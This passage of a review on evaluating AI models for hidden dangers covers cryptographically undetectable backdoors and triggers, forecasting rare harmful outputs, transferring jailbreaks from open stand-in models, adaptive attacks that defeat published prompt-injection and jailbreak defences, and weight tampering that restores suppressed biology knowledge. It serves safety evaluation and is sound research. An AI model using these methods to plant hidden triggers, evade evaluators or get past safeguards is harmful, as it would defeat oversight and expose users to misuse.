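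For a trigger to be common in use and still hard for a clever evaluator to find, somebody has to know where the triggers are. Srivastava solves this with cryptography. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when a secret function turns the second part into the first. The function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse without a secret called a trapdoor. Anyone with the trapdoor can work out the matching second part for any first part, so they can make every input a trigger. An evaluator without the trapdoor would have to guess, with a negligible chance of success.

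This works only if the evaluator can't run the function forwards either. Otherwise they could pick any second part, compute the matching first part and trigger the model immediately. The model has to contain the function to check its inputs, so an evaluator with the weights might be able to run it if they could find the check and work out how it operates.

The large error for evaluators who choose their queries therefore depends on someone hiding a trigger and sharing the secret with whoever sends the real inputs. This fits deliberate sabotage much better than an accidental gap such as snow. The result also depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

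All these results concern worst-case models, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The results require an unsafe model that gives no hint of its trigger on any other input. A real model might give many hints, such as slightly odd answers to requests that resemble the trigger, and a good evaluator could use them to find the trigger. The paper leaves open how much better such an evaluator would do than random sampling.

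### Whether access to the weights solves the problem

Srivastava also gives a result for evaluators with white-box access who use a probe, a test that uses the model's internals to predict whether an input is a trigger. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it clears, minus 1. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

According to the theorem, evaluators can estimate the real-world risk to within a chosen error *e*, with a chosen probability η of failing, if they have at least

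(18 / γ²*e*²) × ln(12/η)

real-world inputs and the same number of test inputs. With γ = 0.8 and both *e* and η at 0.05, this is about 61,700 of each.

The evaluators would therefore need a good probe for behaviour they may never have seen, and a large sample of real-world inputs, which may not exist before release. If they had those inputs, they might not need the probe, because they could run the model on them, judge the answers and take the average. The statistical inequality that Srivastava uses implies that about 740 inputs would give an equally accurate estimate. Most of the theorem's advantage over black-box testing seems to come from the realistic inputs, which an evaluator could use without access to the weights.

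The theorem's formula for correcting the probe's mistakes also gives inaccurate estimates when triggers are uncommon. Suppose 10% of inputs are triggers, the model always does harm on triggers and never on other inputs, and the probe classifies both kinds of input correctly 90% of the time (γ = 0.8). The true risk is 0.10, but the formula's estimate settles at about 0.01 however many inputs the evaluators collect. This error of about 0.09 exceeds 0.05, so 61,700 samples don't guarantee the theorem's stated accuracy. The black-box results don't use a probe, so this problem doesn't affect them.

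Casper and colleagues gave better reasons to want the weights, but some hidden behaviour may escape even an evaluator who has them.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on applications the bank has set aside for testing, but the company has built in a backdoor. The company can get any loan approved by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank's random checks won't reveal the backdoor, because an unaltered application almost never contains the details that trigger it.

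The company can build such a backdoor with digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company adds a signature check to the model and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model produces whatever output the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

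Without the secret key, even someone who has the weights cannot feasibly find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original, because knowing how to check signatures does not make it feasible to forge them. Inspecting the weights might still reveal the signature check, which this design does not hide. An evaluator could then know that the model has a backdoor without being able to trigger it.

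Goldwasser and colleagues also designed backdoors that survive inspection of the weights. These work in simple networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random numbers that stay fixed during training. A dishonest trainer picks numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. In one version, adding a secret key to any input then flips the model's decision. Someone with all the weights and training data can't feasibly tell the network from an honest one, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The trainer can even follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, because only the random numbers need tampering.

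*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes its backdoors as a proof of concept. It does not show that they would survive if developers trained every layer from random weights, as they normally do. A single leaked example would also expose the key, since anyone could subtract the original input from the altered one. The paper also notes that, in the version that flips decisions, people without the key can efficiently find changes to inputs that work even better than the backdoor.

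Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks in July 2026. Their backdoored networks are so close to networks without a backdoor that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing. Only someone who holds the secret can feasibly take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same output, which is a more limited power than choosing the output.

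The result also applies only to certain networks. The first layer must be random and stay frozen during training. In the remaining layers, small changes in the input must produce small changes in the output, and small changes in the output must come only from small changes in the input. Large language models don't normally have a frozen random first layer, so the proof doesn't cover them. Other researchers have designed white-box undetectable backdoors for some language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these designs far from practical.

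### Who could plant one

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data can't achieve the same secrecy. Suppose the attacker labels some training examples according to a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and the model learns the rule. The training procedure is then a method for learning the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

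Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but did no better than chance when learning the rule would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof is of limited help to evaluators who can only query the model. It assumes a defender who has the weights and many inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, while these evaluators may have no triggers to start from. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists or finding the first trigger. But the proof does narrow down who could plant a backdoor that stays secret in this strong sense. The attacker would have to control something beyond the labels, such as the weights or the randomness used in training, which points to the developer or an insider.

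Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. A developer could prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed training procedure with random numbers it didn't choose. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training, which is a serious obstacle for a frontier model. Users could also add random noise to each input and average the model's outputs. This cancels backdoors that rely on small changes to the input, but only if users know roughly how small the changes are. A few more rounds of training may not help, because a backdoor based on signatures can survive them.

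### Forecasting from the worst questions in a sample

Evaluators can learn more from a sample by recording each question's chance of producing a harmful answer. Two questions might both get a refusal, even though one has a 1% chance of a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the elicitation probability, and use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the model's behavior in a much larger deployment.

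The method relies on a regular pattern in the worst questions. It takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities, converts each probability *p* to a score of −ln(−ln *p*), and fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a question is. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of questions.

Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst question in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A model that refused all 1,000 test questions might therefore give a harmful answer to one of the next 100,000 about once in 60 attempts.

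Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average miss was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. These were mostly errors about very small probabilities, since the average difference between the forecast and the true probability was less than 0.02. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

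Most of these tests used token probabilities to calculate the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which an evaluator with only queries can't do. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead asked each of 10,000 questions at least 100 times and counted the harmful answers. An evaluator could do this with queries alone, but it takes at least a million answers. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst question would have a better than even chance of getting a harmful answer.

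The method assumes that the test questions and later questions come from the same source. That assumption might hold for an attacker who runs an automated tool with fixed instructions and keeps trying whatever it produces. The method would probably underestimate an attacker who learns from each failure, a case Jones and colleagues say they didn't study. The ten worst test questions must also be extreme enough to show the pattern. The forecast would miss a well-hidden backdoor, because the elicitation probabilities of ordinary questions don't reveal it.

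### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

Measuring very small elicitation probabilities by asking repeatedly is slow. With access to the weights, Angell and colleagues can use importance sampling to do it with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They alter the model's activations to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, and draw answers from that version. They then correct for the change by counting a harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original as a thousandth of a harmful answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

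They also used these estimates to predict the worst results on unseen questions, much as Jones and colleagues did. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers had split a set of reworded questions at random, so rewordings of the same question could appear on both sides of the split. This makes prediction easier than it would be for new kinds of question.

Importance sampling of this kind estimates the risk of a given question. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a harder problem, estimating how often random inputs will produce a particular output when almost none do. They used tiny language models of one, two and four layers, and outputs that appear between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. To find the true rates, they ran each model on more than 4 billion random inputs of each type. They limited each estimation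 method to the equivalent of about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

One study compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. The first used gradients to search for inputs that produce the output, and corrected for the search by importance sampling. The second, activation extrapolation, didn't need to find any such input. Its best version recorded the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, split each recording into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. About 65,000 recordings give over 4 billion combinations, some of which may produce the rare output. The method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

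Searching worked better overall, but some inputs are infeasible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length, from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers. Similarly, an evaluator might show that a model has some chance of a catastrophic output without finding the input that causes it. This would be very useful against hidden triggers, but it couldn't expose the white-box undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because any efficient estimate that differed between honest and backdoored networks would itself detect the backdoor.

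Later work on the same small models makes the search methods look less reliable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that these methods often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest outputs because they never found an input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust such estimates before scoring them, but a real evaluator wouldn't know those probabilities. Activation extrapolation avoided the zeros but tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves step by step through possible activations towards the rare output, and its estimates were less biased but varied more. An evaluator who fears missing a catastrophe might still prefer activation extrapolation because it errs on the high side.

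All these experiments used inputs from a precisely defined random source and outputs of a single word or part of a word. Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, which are very different from requests written by a person. The harmful behaviour that evaluators care about usually takes many words or actions.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, how the activations will vary. In some cases this took less than a hundredth of the computing that sampling needed for the same accuracy, and the advantage grew as the outputs became rarer. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, and the inputs followed a bell curve.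 Extending the method to a trained language model would mean handling weights that have structure and inputs that nobody can describe so simply.

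## Using an open model as a stand-in for the closed one

Evaluators who can only query a closed model can still make some use of gradients. Like attackers, they can use an open-weight model's gradients to develop attacks on it, then try the successful ones on the closed model. An attack that works on both is said to transfer.

Developing attacks on a stand-in takes time and computing power that the evaluators could spend attacking the target directly. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how much gradients help in finding harmful prompts, which seems to be less than one might expect.

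### How much gradients help

The best-known gradient-based attack on language models is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and gradually changes the string until the model starts to comply. At each step, the method uses the gradient to find promising changes, tries some of them, and keeps the best. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish, and it sometimes works on other requests and other models.

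GCG is slow because gradients only guide the search, and it still has to try a great many token replacements. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* that work out to about 256,000 queries for one 20-token suffix. They consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

Their paper tested 12 published defences. Some defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content for themselves. Others defend against prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material, such as a calendar entry, that the model reads while working for another person. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a standard automated attack with limited resources. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks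 to each defence and used much greater resources.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions tell the model which text to trust or what to refuse | 95% or more against all three |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of known attacks | 96% to 100% against all three |
| Filtering | A separate model screens the text for attacks | 90% or more against three, 71% against one |
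| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test that an attack should disturb | 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

The rates come from different sets of tasks, so they don't rank the defences.

The four kinds of attack all repeatedly propose a prompt, score the result and revise the best attempts. One used gradients. Another used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that score well. In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts based on their scores. More than 500 people wrote the remaining attacks in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

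Only one defence, a safety prompt called RPO, was tested against both the gradient attack and reinforcement learning. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. Both rates are too close to 100% for the comparison to settle much. The reinforcement-learning attack also had more than query access. Its scores depended partly on how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful answer, which can't be calculated without token probabilities. The result suggests that an attacker with token probabilities may not need gradients, at least against a weak defence.

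People did better than the search attack on the 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. But the people had many independent tries at each scenario, while the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

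Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a broader comparison in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review paper in computer security). They ran 16 query-only attacks and four white-box attacks, which need access to a model's internals, against the same five small open models. When a model had safely answered a harmful question asked plainly, the query-only attacks drew a harmful answer in 21.2% of cases and the white-box attacks in 22.5%.

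The best attack matters more to an evaluator than the average, and by that measure white-box access helped somewhat. The strongest white-box attack beat the strongest query-only attack on four of the five models, by between 1 and 11 percentage points. On the fifth, Qwen3-8B, the strongest query-only attack scored 97% and the strongest white-box attack 78%. The white-box attacks averaged only about 59 logged calls per question, so a larger budget might have improved their results.

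### Jailbreaks that experts found

Skilled people have broken the safeguards on recent frontier models in hours. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that experts at AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many requests. It produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns.

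OpenAI doesn't say in the card what access the experts had. In earlier tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI had given AISI helpful-only models and the reasoning of its safety monitors, and AISI could have some protections switched off. AISI may have had similar access for GPT-5.5, but that is a guess, so we can't infer from the six hours how long a customer would take to find the same attack. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem.

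AISI's access is clearer for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's next model. According to OpenAI, AISI had "extensive grey box access", which included the exact wording of the company's policies, the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on what the filters had flagged. This is still less access than having the weights. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

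OpenAI, which has the weights, also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using over 700,000 GPU hours. With the safeguards running, the best jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks on CyberGym, the test of finding known security flaws. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the figure fell to 0%.

We can't conclude that AISI's experts did better than 80 years of computing, because OpenAI doesn't state how much of the search used gradients or whether both efforts faced the same version of the safeguards. The 0% success rate also applies only to one attack that OpenAI already knew about. Given what AISI found, it would be badly misleading as a success rate for attacks on GPT-5.6 in general.

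Gradients seem useful for finding harmful prompts, but far from essential. Good feedback and the freedom to keep adapting an attack may matter more. Evaluators should use a stand-in as an extra source of attacks and still have skilled people attack the target itself.

### The same attacks on open and closed models

A stand-in is most useful if it fails in the same ways as the target. Hong and colleagues also ran their 16 query-only attacks on six large models reached through an API, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. One of the six, DeepSeek-V3, has public weights, so the results compare large models behind an API with small models on the researchers' own computers, rather than closed models with open ones. The researchers used the same 100 harmful questions for each model.

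| | Six large models behind an API | Five small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain questions | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Safe answer to the plain question, harmful answer under attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Harmful answer to the plain question, safe answer under attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| All harmful answers under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The last row is roughly the first plus the second minus the third. The attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups. The small models look about ten points easier to attack in the last row mainly because they answered so many undisguised harmful questions.

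The third row shows how a small model can be a misleading stand-in. Many attacks disguise a request, for example as a coding task, and the small models sometimes misinterpreted the disguised request. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain questions but only 24.8% of the disguised or otherwise altered ones. The rate was lower because the model failed to interpret the attacks, and an evaluator could easily mistake that failure for resistance.

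Hong and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to access alone, because the models in the two groups also differ in size, safety training and their providers' policies. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make a given attack prompt more likely to work on it.

Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, put the difference much higher in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, saying that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Both findings can be true, because Hong and colleagues used a fixed list of attacks, whereas Davies mostly measured how long it took to break a system. Besides refusal training, a closed system may have filters and monitors, which could make an expert take much longer to break it without changing how the underlying model responds to a given attack.

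Closed models also differ widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. AISI reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to Davies's talk, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. An open model with the same capability scores as the closed target could therefore be far easier to jailbreak.

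### Designing the test

Evaluators first choose one or more stand-ins. A good stand-in should be capable enough to understand the attacks that might work on the target and have safety training that is hard to get past. Sufficiently capable stand-ins have become easier to find for cyber tasks. In 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

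A copy trained on the target's answers might be a closer match, since it could learn the target's refusals as well as its knowledge. The evaluators would need the developer's permission to collect enough answers. They also couldn't assume that the copy's refusals come from the same internal mechanisms as the target's, and a gradient-based attack exploits those mechanisms. Using several stand-ins from different developers is an easier precaution, because an attack that works on all of them is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one.

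Next, the evaluators develop attacks on the stand-ins within a fixed budget. They should use several methods, including attacks written by people, and hold back some questions to check whether the attacks work on new ones. They should also try a broad range of these attacks on the target, because the best attack on a stand-in may not be the best on the target. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, one attack was the strongest of 16 on all five small models, but on only one of the six models behind an API.

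The evaluators then replay the attacks on the target, with all the safeguards the attacker in their threat model would face. They should allow the same number of tries per question on both models and use the same judge. If the developer lets them, they can repeat the test with the filters off to learn whether the filters or the model stopped each attack.

The results should include the attacks' success rates on both the stand-in and the target, and how often each model gives harmful answers to plain questions, because the success rate on the target is hard to interpret alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacks succeed on 5% of questions put to the target. If they succeed on 80% with the stand-in, the attacks are strong but mostly fail to transfer. If they succeed on only 6% with the stand-in, the attacks are weak, and the target has hardly been tested. And if the target gives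 harmful answers to 4% of the plain questions, the attacks may have added almost nothing.

### When attacks transfer

Nobody can yet reliably predict which attacks will transfer, but researchers have found some patterns. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied four open models with 1 to 13 billion weights: Llama 3.2, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Vicuna. They used GCG to produce 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tested whether the suffixes also worked on other requests and, in some cases, on other models.

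Their explanation relies on a refusal direction, which researchers find by averaging a model's activations over many harmful requests and subtracting the average over many harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

Suppose a toy model has two activations, which average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference, (2, 0), so only the first activation matters for refusal. A harmful request produces activations of (2.5, 1), and adding a suffix changes them to (1.5, 1.6). The suffix has moved the activations 1 unit away from refusal and 0.6 units perpendicular to the refusal direction.

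Three properties went with successful transfer:

- The request without a suffix activated the refusal direction only weakly.
- The suffix pushed the activations strongly away from refusal.
- The suffix also moved the activations sideways, although this mattered less and varied between models.

On every model, similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Evaluators who discard every attack that fails in development may therefore throw away some that would have worked on the target.

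All three properties are correlations in small models, and measuring them requires access to activations. An evaluator can measure them on a stand-in but not on a closed target, so the evaluator can't use them to predict what will happen on the target.

Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 was much harder to attack than Qwen, so perhaps an attack strong enough to beat a well-defended model will also beat a weaker one, while the reverse is less likely. This result comes from only one pair of small models. If the pattern holds more widely, it is inconvenient for evaluators, who usually have to transfer attacks from a stand-in with weaker safeguards to a target with stronger ones.

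OpenAI ran a similar test on a recent closed model, using its own earlier models instead of an open stand-in. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had produced to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI replayed these prompts on GPT-6 Astra without the released product's filters, and Astra refused most of them. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise its attackers.

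In a separate account, OpenAI put the refusal rate on its cyber jailbreak evaluations at 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not state whether these evaluations used the same prompts. If they did, the comparison would be unfair to the older model, because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Even so, about one request in twelve got past Astra's refusal training.

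Replaying old attacks shows how well a new model resists existing attacks, but not how well it resists attackers who adapt to it. OpenAI tested adaptive attacks separately, using automated attackers that changed their approach over several turns in response to Astra's answers. It reported the results by the attacker's budget and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt within that budget.

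### Calibrating the result

Suppose attacks from a stand-in succeed on 5% of the questions put to a closed model. Evaluators can't directly measure how often an attacker with that model's weights would find a harmful prompt, but they can run both kinds of attack on open models to see how much a stand-in test usually misses.

In each rehearsal, the evaluators treat one open model as if it were closed. They develop attacks on a different open model and replay them on the first. They then use the first model's weights to attack it directly and compare the two success rates. All the numbers in this table are invented.

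| Open model treated as closed | White-box attacks on it | Attacks transferred from a stand-in | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 48% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 24% | 40% |
| Model C | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Model D | 70% | 7% | 10% |

Attacks developed on the stand-ins succeeded 10% to 60% as often as white-box attacks. If the real target falls within the same range, a 5% success rate for transferred attacks suggests a white-box rate between about 8% (5% ÷ 0.6) and 50% (5% ÷ 0.1). These rates would lead to very different decisions, and the evaluators can't tell from the stand-in test which is closer to the truth.

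The range gets wider if the evaluators allow for chance. With 5 successes on 100 questions, the true transferred rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Dividing 11% by 0.1 gives more than 100%, so the calibration no longer sets an upper limit on the white-box rate. With 50 successes on 1,000 questions, the transferred rate would be between about 4% and 6.5%, and the white-box rate between about 6% and 65%. More questions can't narrow that last range much further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between the rehearsals.

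Four rehearsals are also too few to show the full range of results, and the real target may differ from all the models used. Frontier models are larger than the open models that most evaluators can afford to attack with gradients, and they often have stronger safeguards. If attacks transfer poorly from weak models to strong ones, as they did from Qwen to Llama 3.2, the share recovered on a frontier model could be less than 10%. Evaluators can make the rehearsals more realistic by choosing well-defended open models as pretend targets, putting filters in front of them, and using weaker models as stand-ins.

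The white-box success rates in the rehearsals are also lower bounds, since a better attack might have succeeded more often. The calibration covers only the search for prompts. Someone who holds the weights can also change them, and even a well-calibrated transferred success rate does not show what the altered model would do.

I have used percentages of questions here, but the same method works for other measures, such as the number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak.

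### When nothing transfers

Calibration breaks down when no attack transfers, because dividing zero by any recovery share gives an estimated white-box rate of zero, even though white-box attacks might still succeed. If none of 300 attacks on different questions succeeds, the rule from random testing gives an upper limit of about 1% for the transferred rate. Dividing that limit by a recovery share of 10% shows that the white-box rate could still be about 10%.

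The attacks may have failed for reasons other than the target's robustness. Attacks from a stand-in are a fixed list by the time they reach the target, and fixed lists are the kind of test that made the 12 defences look strong. Nasr and colleagues found that a standard prompt injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, a closed model with no added defence. Their search attack, which adapted to the model's responses, succeeded in 75% of cases. When it succeeded, it typically needed about 58 queries.

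The stand-in may also be too weak to show which attacks work on the closed model. Hong and colleagues tested attacks that disguise a request through changes such as codes or other languages. These turned a harmful answer into a safe one in 24.1% of cases on small models, compared with 4.7% on large ones. Evaluators who developed their attacks on a small model might well drop this kind of attack. But one of them was the most successful attack on Claude Sonnet 4, working 68% of the time, compared with an average of 11% for all 16 attacks.

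Or a filter may have recognised the wording of the attacks, in which case a small change might get them through. An attacker who saw the first version fail would try others.

A successful transfer is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because it shows that people without the target's weights can get past its safeguards. When nothing transfers, evaluators should use the failed attacks as starting points for a search on the target itself. A partial answer or a refusal that comes late might show which attacks are worth adapting.

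### Judging whether the attacks were strong enough

A low success rate can come from strong safeguards or from weak attacks. To tell which, evaluators need to know roughly how close their pool of attacks comes to the worst an attacker could do. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this for image classifiers, where an attack looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model mislabel it.

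Scionis and colleagues run every attack in a large pool on every picture and record the smallest change that works for each picture. Suppose that, for three pictures, one attack needs changes of size 2, 6 and 5, while another needs 4, 3 and 5. The smallest changes are 2, 3 and 5, which neither attack achieves alone. They then plot the share of pictures on which no attack succeeds at each size of change, and call this curve the attack frontier. They can score any combination of attacks that needs less compute by how close its own curve comes to the frontier.

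The combinations did better with more queries. Under one measure of the size of a change, a combination limited to 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, on 8 of 13 defended models. With 12,000 queries, it did so on all 13.

The frontier shows only the best that this pool of attacks can do, so if every attack misses the same weakness, the frontier misses it too. Language models pose a further problem because they have no obvious equivalent to the size of a change in a picture. Evaluators could instead plot success against the number of attempts or the hours of expert work, much as OpenAI did with the attacker's budget for Astra.

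Evaluators can also check how much each new attack adds. Hong and colleagues tested one attack on Qwen3-8B four times, each time with a different language model writing the prompts. The success rates ranged from 27% to 61%, but at least one of the four versions succeeded on 88% of the questions. An evaluator who had used only the weakest version would have reported less than a third of the combined rate.

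GPT-4o mini's prompts succeeded on 44 of the 100 questions and GPT-5.2's on 42. If the two sets of successes were unrelated, they would share about 0.44 × 0.42 × 100, or 18 questions, on average, and they did share 18. So in this experiment, whether a question survived one version was almost no help in predicting whether it would survive the other. Such a small overlap suggests that a pool of attacks is still missing many successes, while a large overlap is more reassuring, provided that the attacks differ from each other.

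Evaluators should be careful about stopping when extra attempts no longer help. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues used mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, but human attackers went on to break all the scenarios where it had failed. Levelling off is a good reason to try a different kind of attack, preferably with people who haven't seen the earlier ones.

The automated part of the pool also needs regular updates. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A pool assembled in 2025 wouldn't include it, so a good score against that pool would be out of date.

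## Testing what happens if the weights are altered

In a tampering test, evaluators change a model's weights or activations and then measure what the changed model can do. They usually fine-tune the model on a small set of examples, but they can also delete some weights or adjust activations while the model runs. If a small change makes a dangerous ability reappear, safety training had only hidden it.

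Evaluators can use such tests to simulate an attacker who has stolen or downloaded the weights and could make the same changes. They can also use them to estimate the risk from attackers who can only query the model. If a little retraining restores a suppressed ability, an undiscovered prompt might restore it too, so the altered model's score serves as a cautious estimate of what such a prompt could recover.

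### Testing beyond the expected load

Evaluators can't try every prompt, so Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, propose testing whether a model's safeguards survive a stress that goes beyond prompts, such as changes to its weights. Engineers similarly design buildings to bear several times the expected load, because they can't foresee everything that will happen to a building.

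Anyone who holds the weights can also type prompts, so the best possible attack with the weights must be at least as good as the best possible prompt. But testers run only a handful of fine-tuning jobs, and an undiscovered prompt could still do better than all of them.

The comparison with buildings is also loose. An engineer measures load and strength in the same units, and so can say that a beam will bear three times the expected weight, but nobody knows how to convert fine-tuning steps into an equivalent number of jailbreaks. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether tampering usually recovers more capability than prompting does.

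### Bringing back suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. It scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Guessing would score 25%. The researchers applied eight methods of suppressing this knowledge and saved eight snapshots of the model during each. Including one model released by another team, they had 65 models in total.

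Every model was attacked in 11 ways. Five attacks used prompts, and the other six tampered with the model: two altered its activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, including one that used only ordinary encyclopedia text. This table gives the scores for the original model and for the best snapshot from four of the methods.

| Suppression method | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
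|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting did best on the paper's combined measure of suppression and general usefulness. An evaluator using only the five prompt attacks would have raised the model's score by two points and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering with the weights brought back nearly all of the knowledge. TAR resisted tampering much better, but the TAR model had trouble writing fluently, so few people would want to use it.

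According to the paper, fine-tuning restored the suppressed knowledge within 16 training steps, each of which is one update to the weights, although the appendix lists four of the nine fine-tuning runs at 25 to 50 steps. The exact limit matters little, because a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning also took little compute, running the model a few dozen times at most, compared with thousands of times for the gradient-based prompt searches.

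Che and colleagues then compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. For a harder check, AISI supplied a prompt attack that it kept secret from the authors outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

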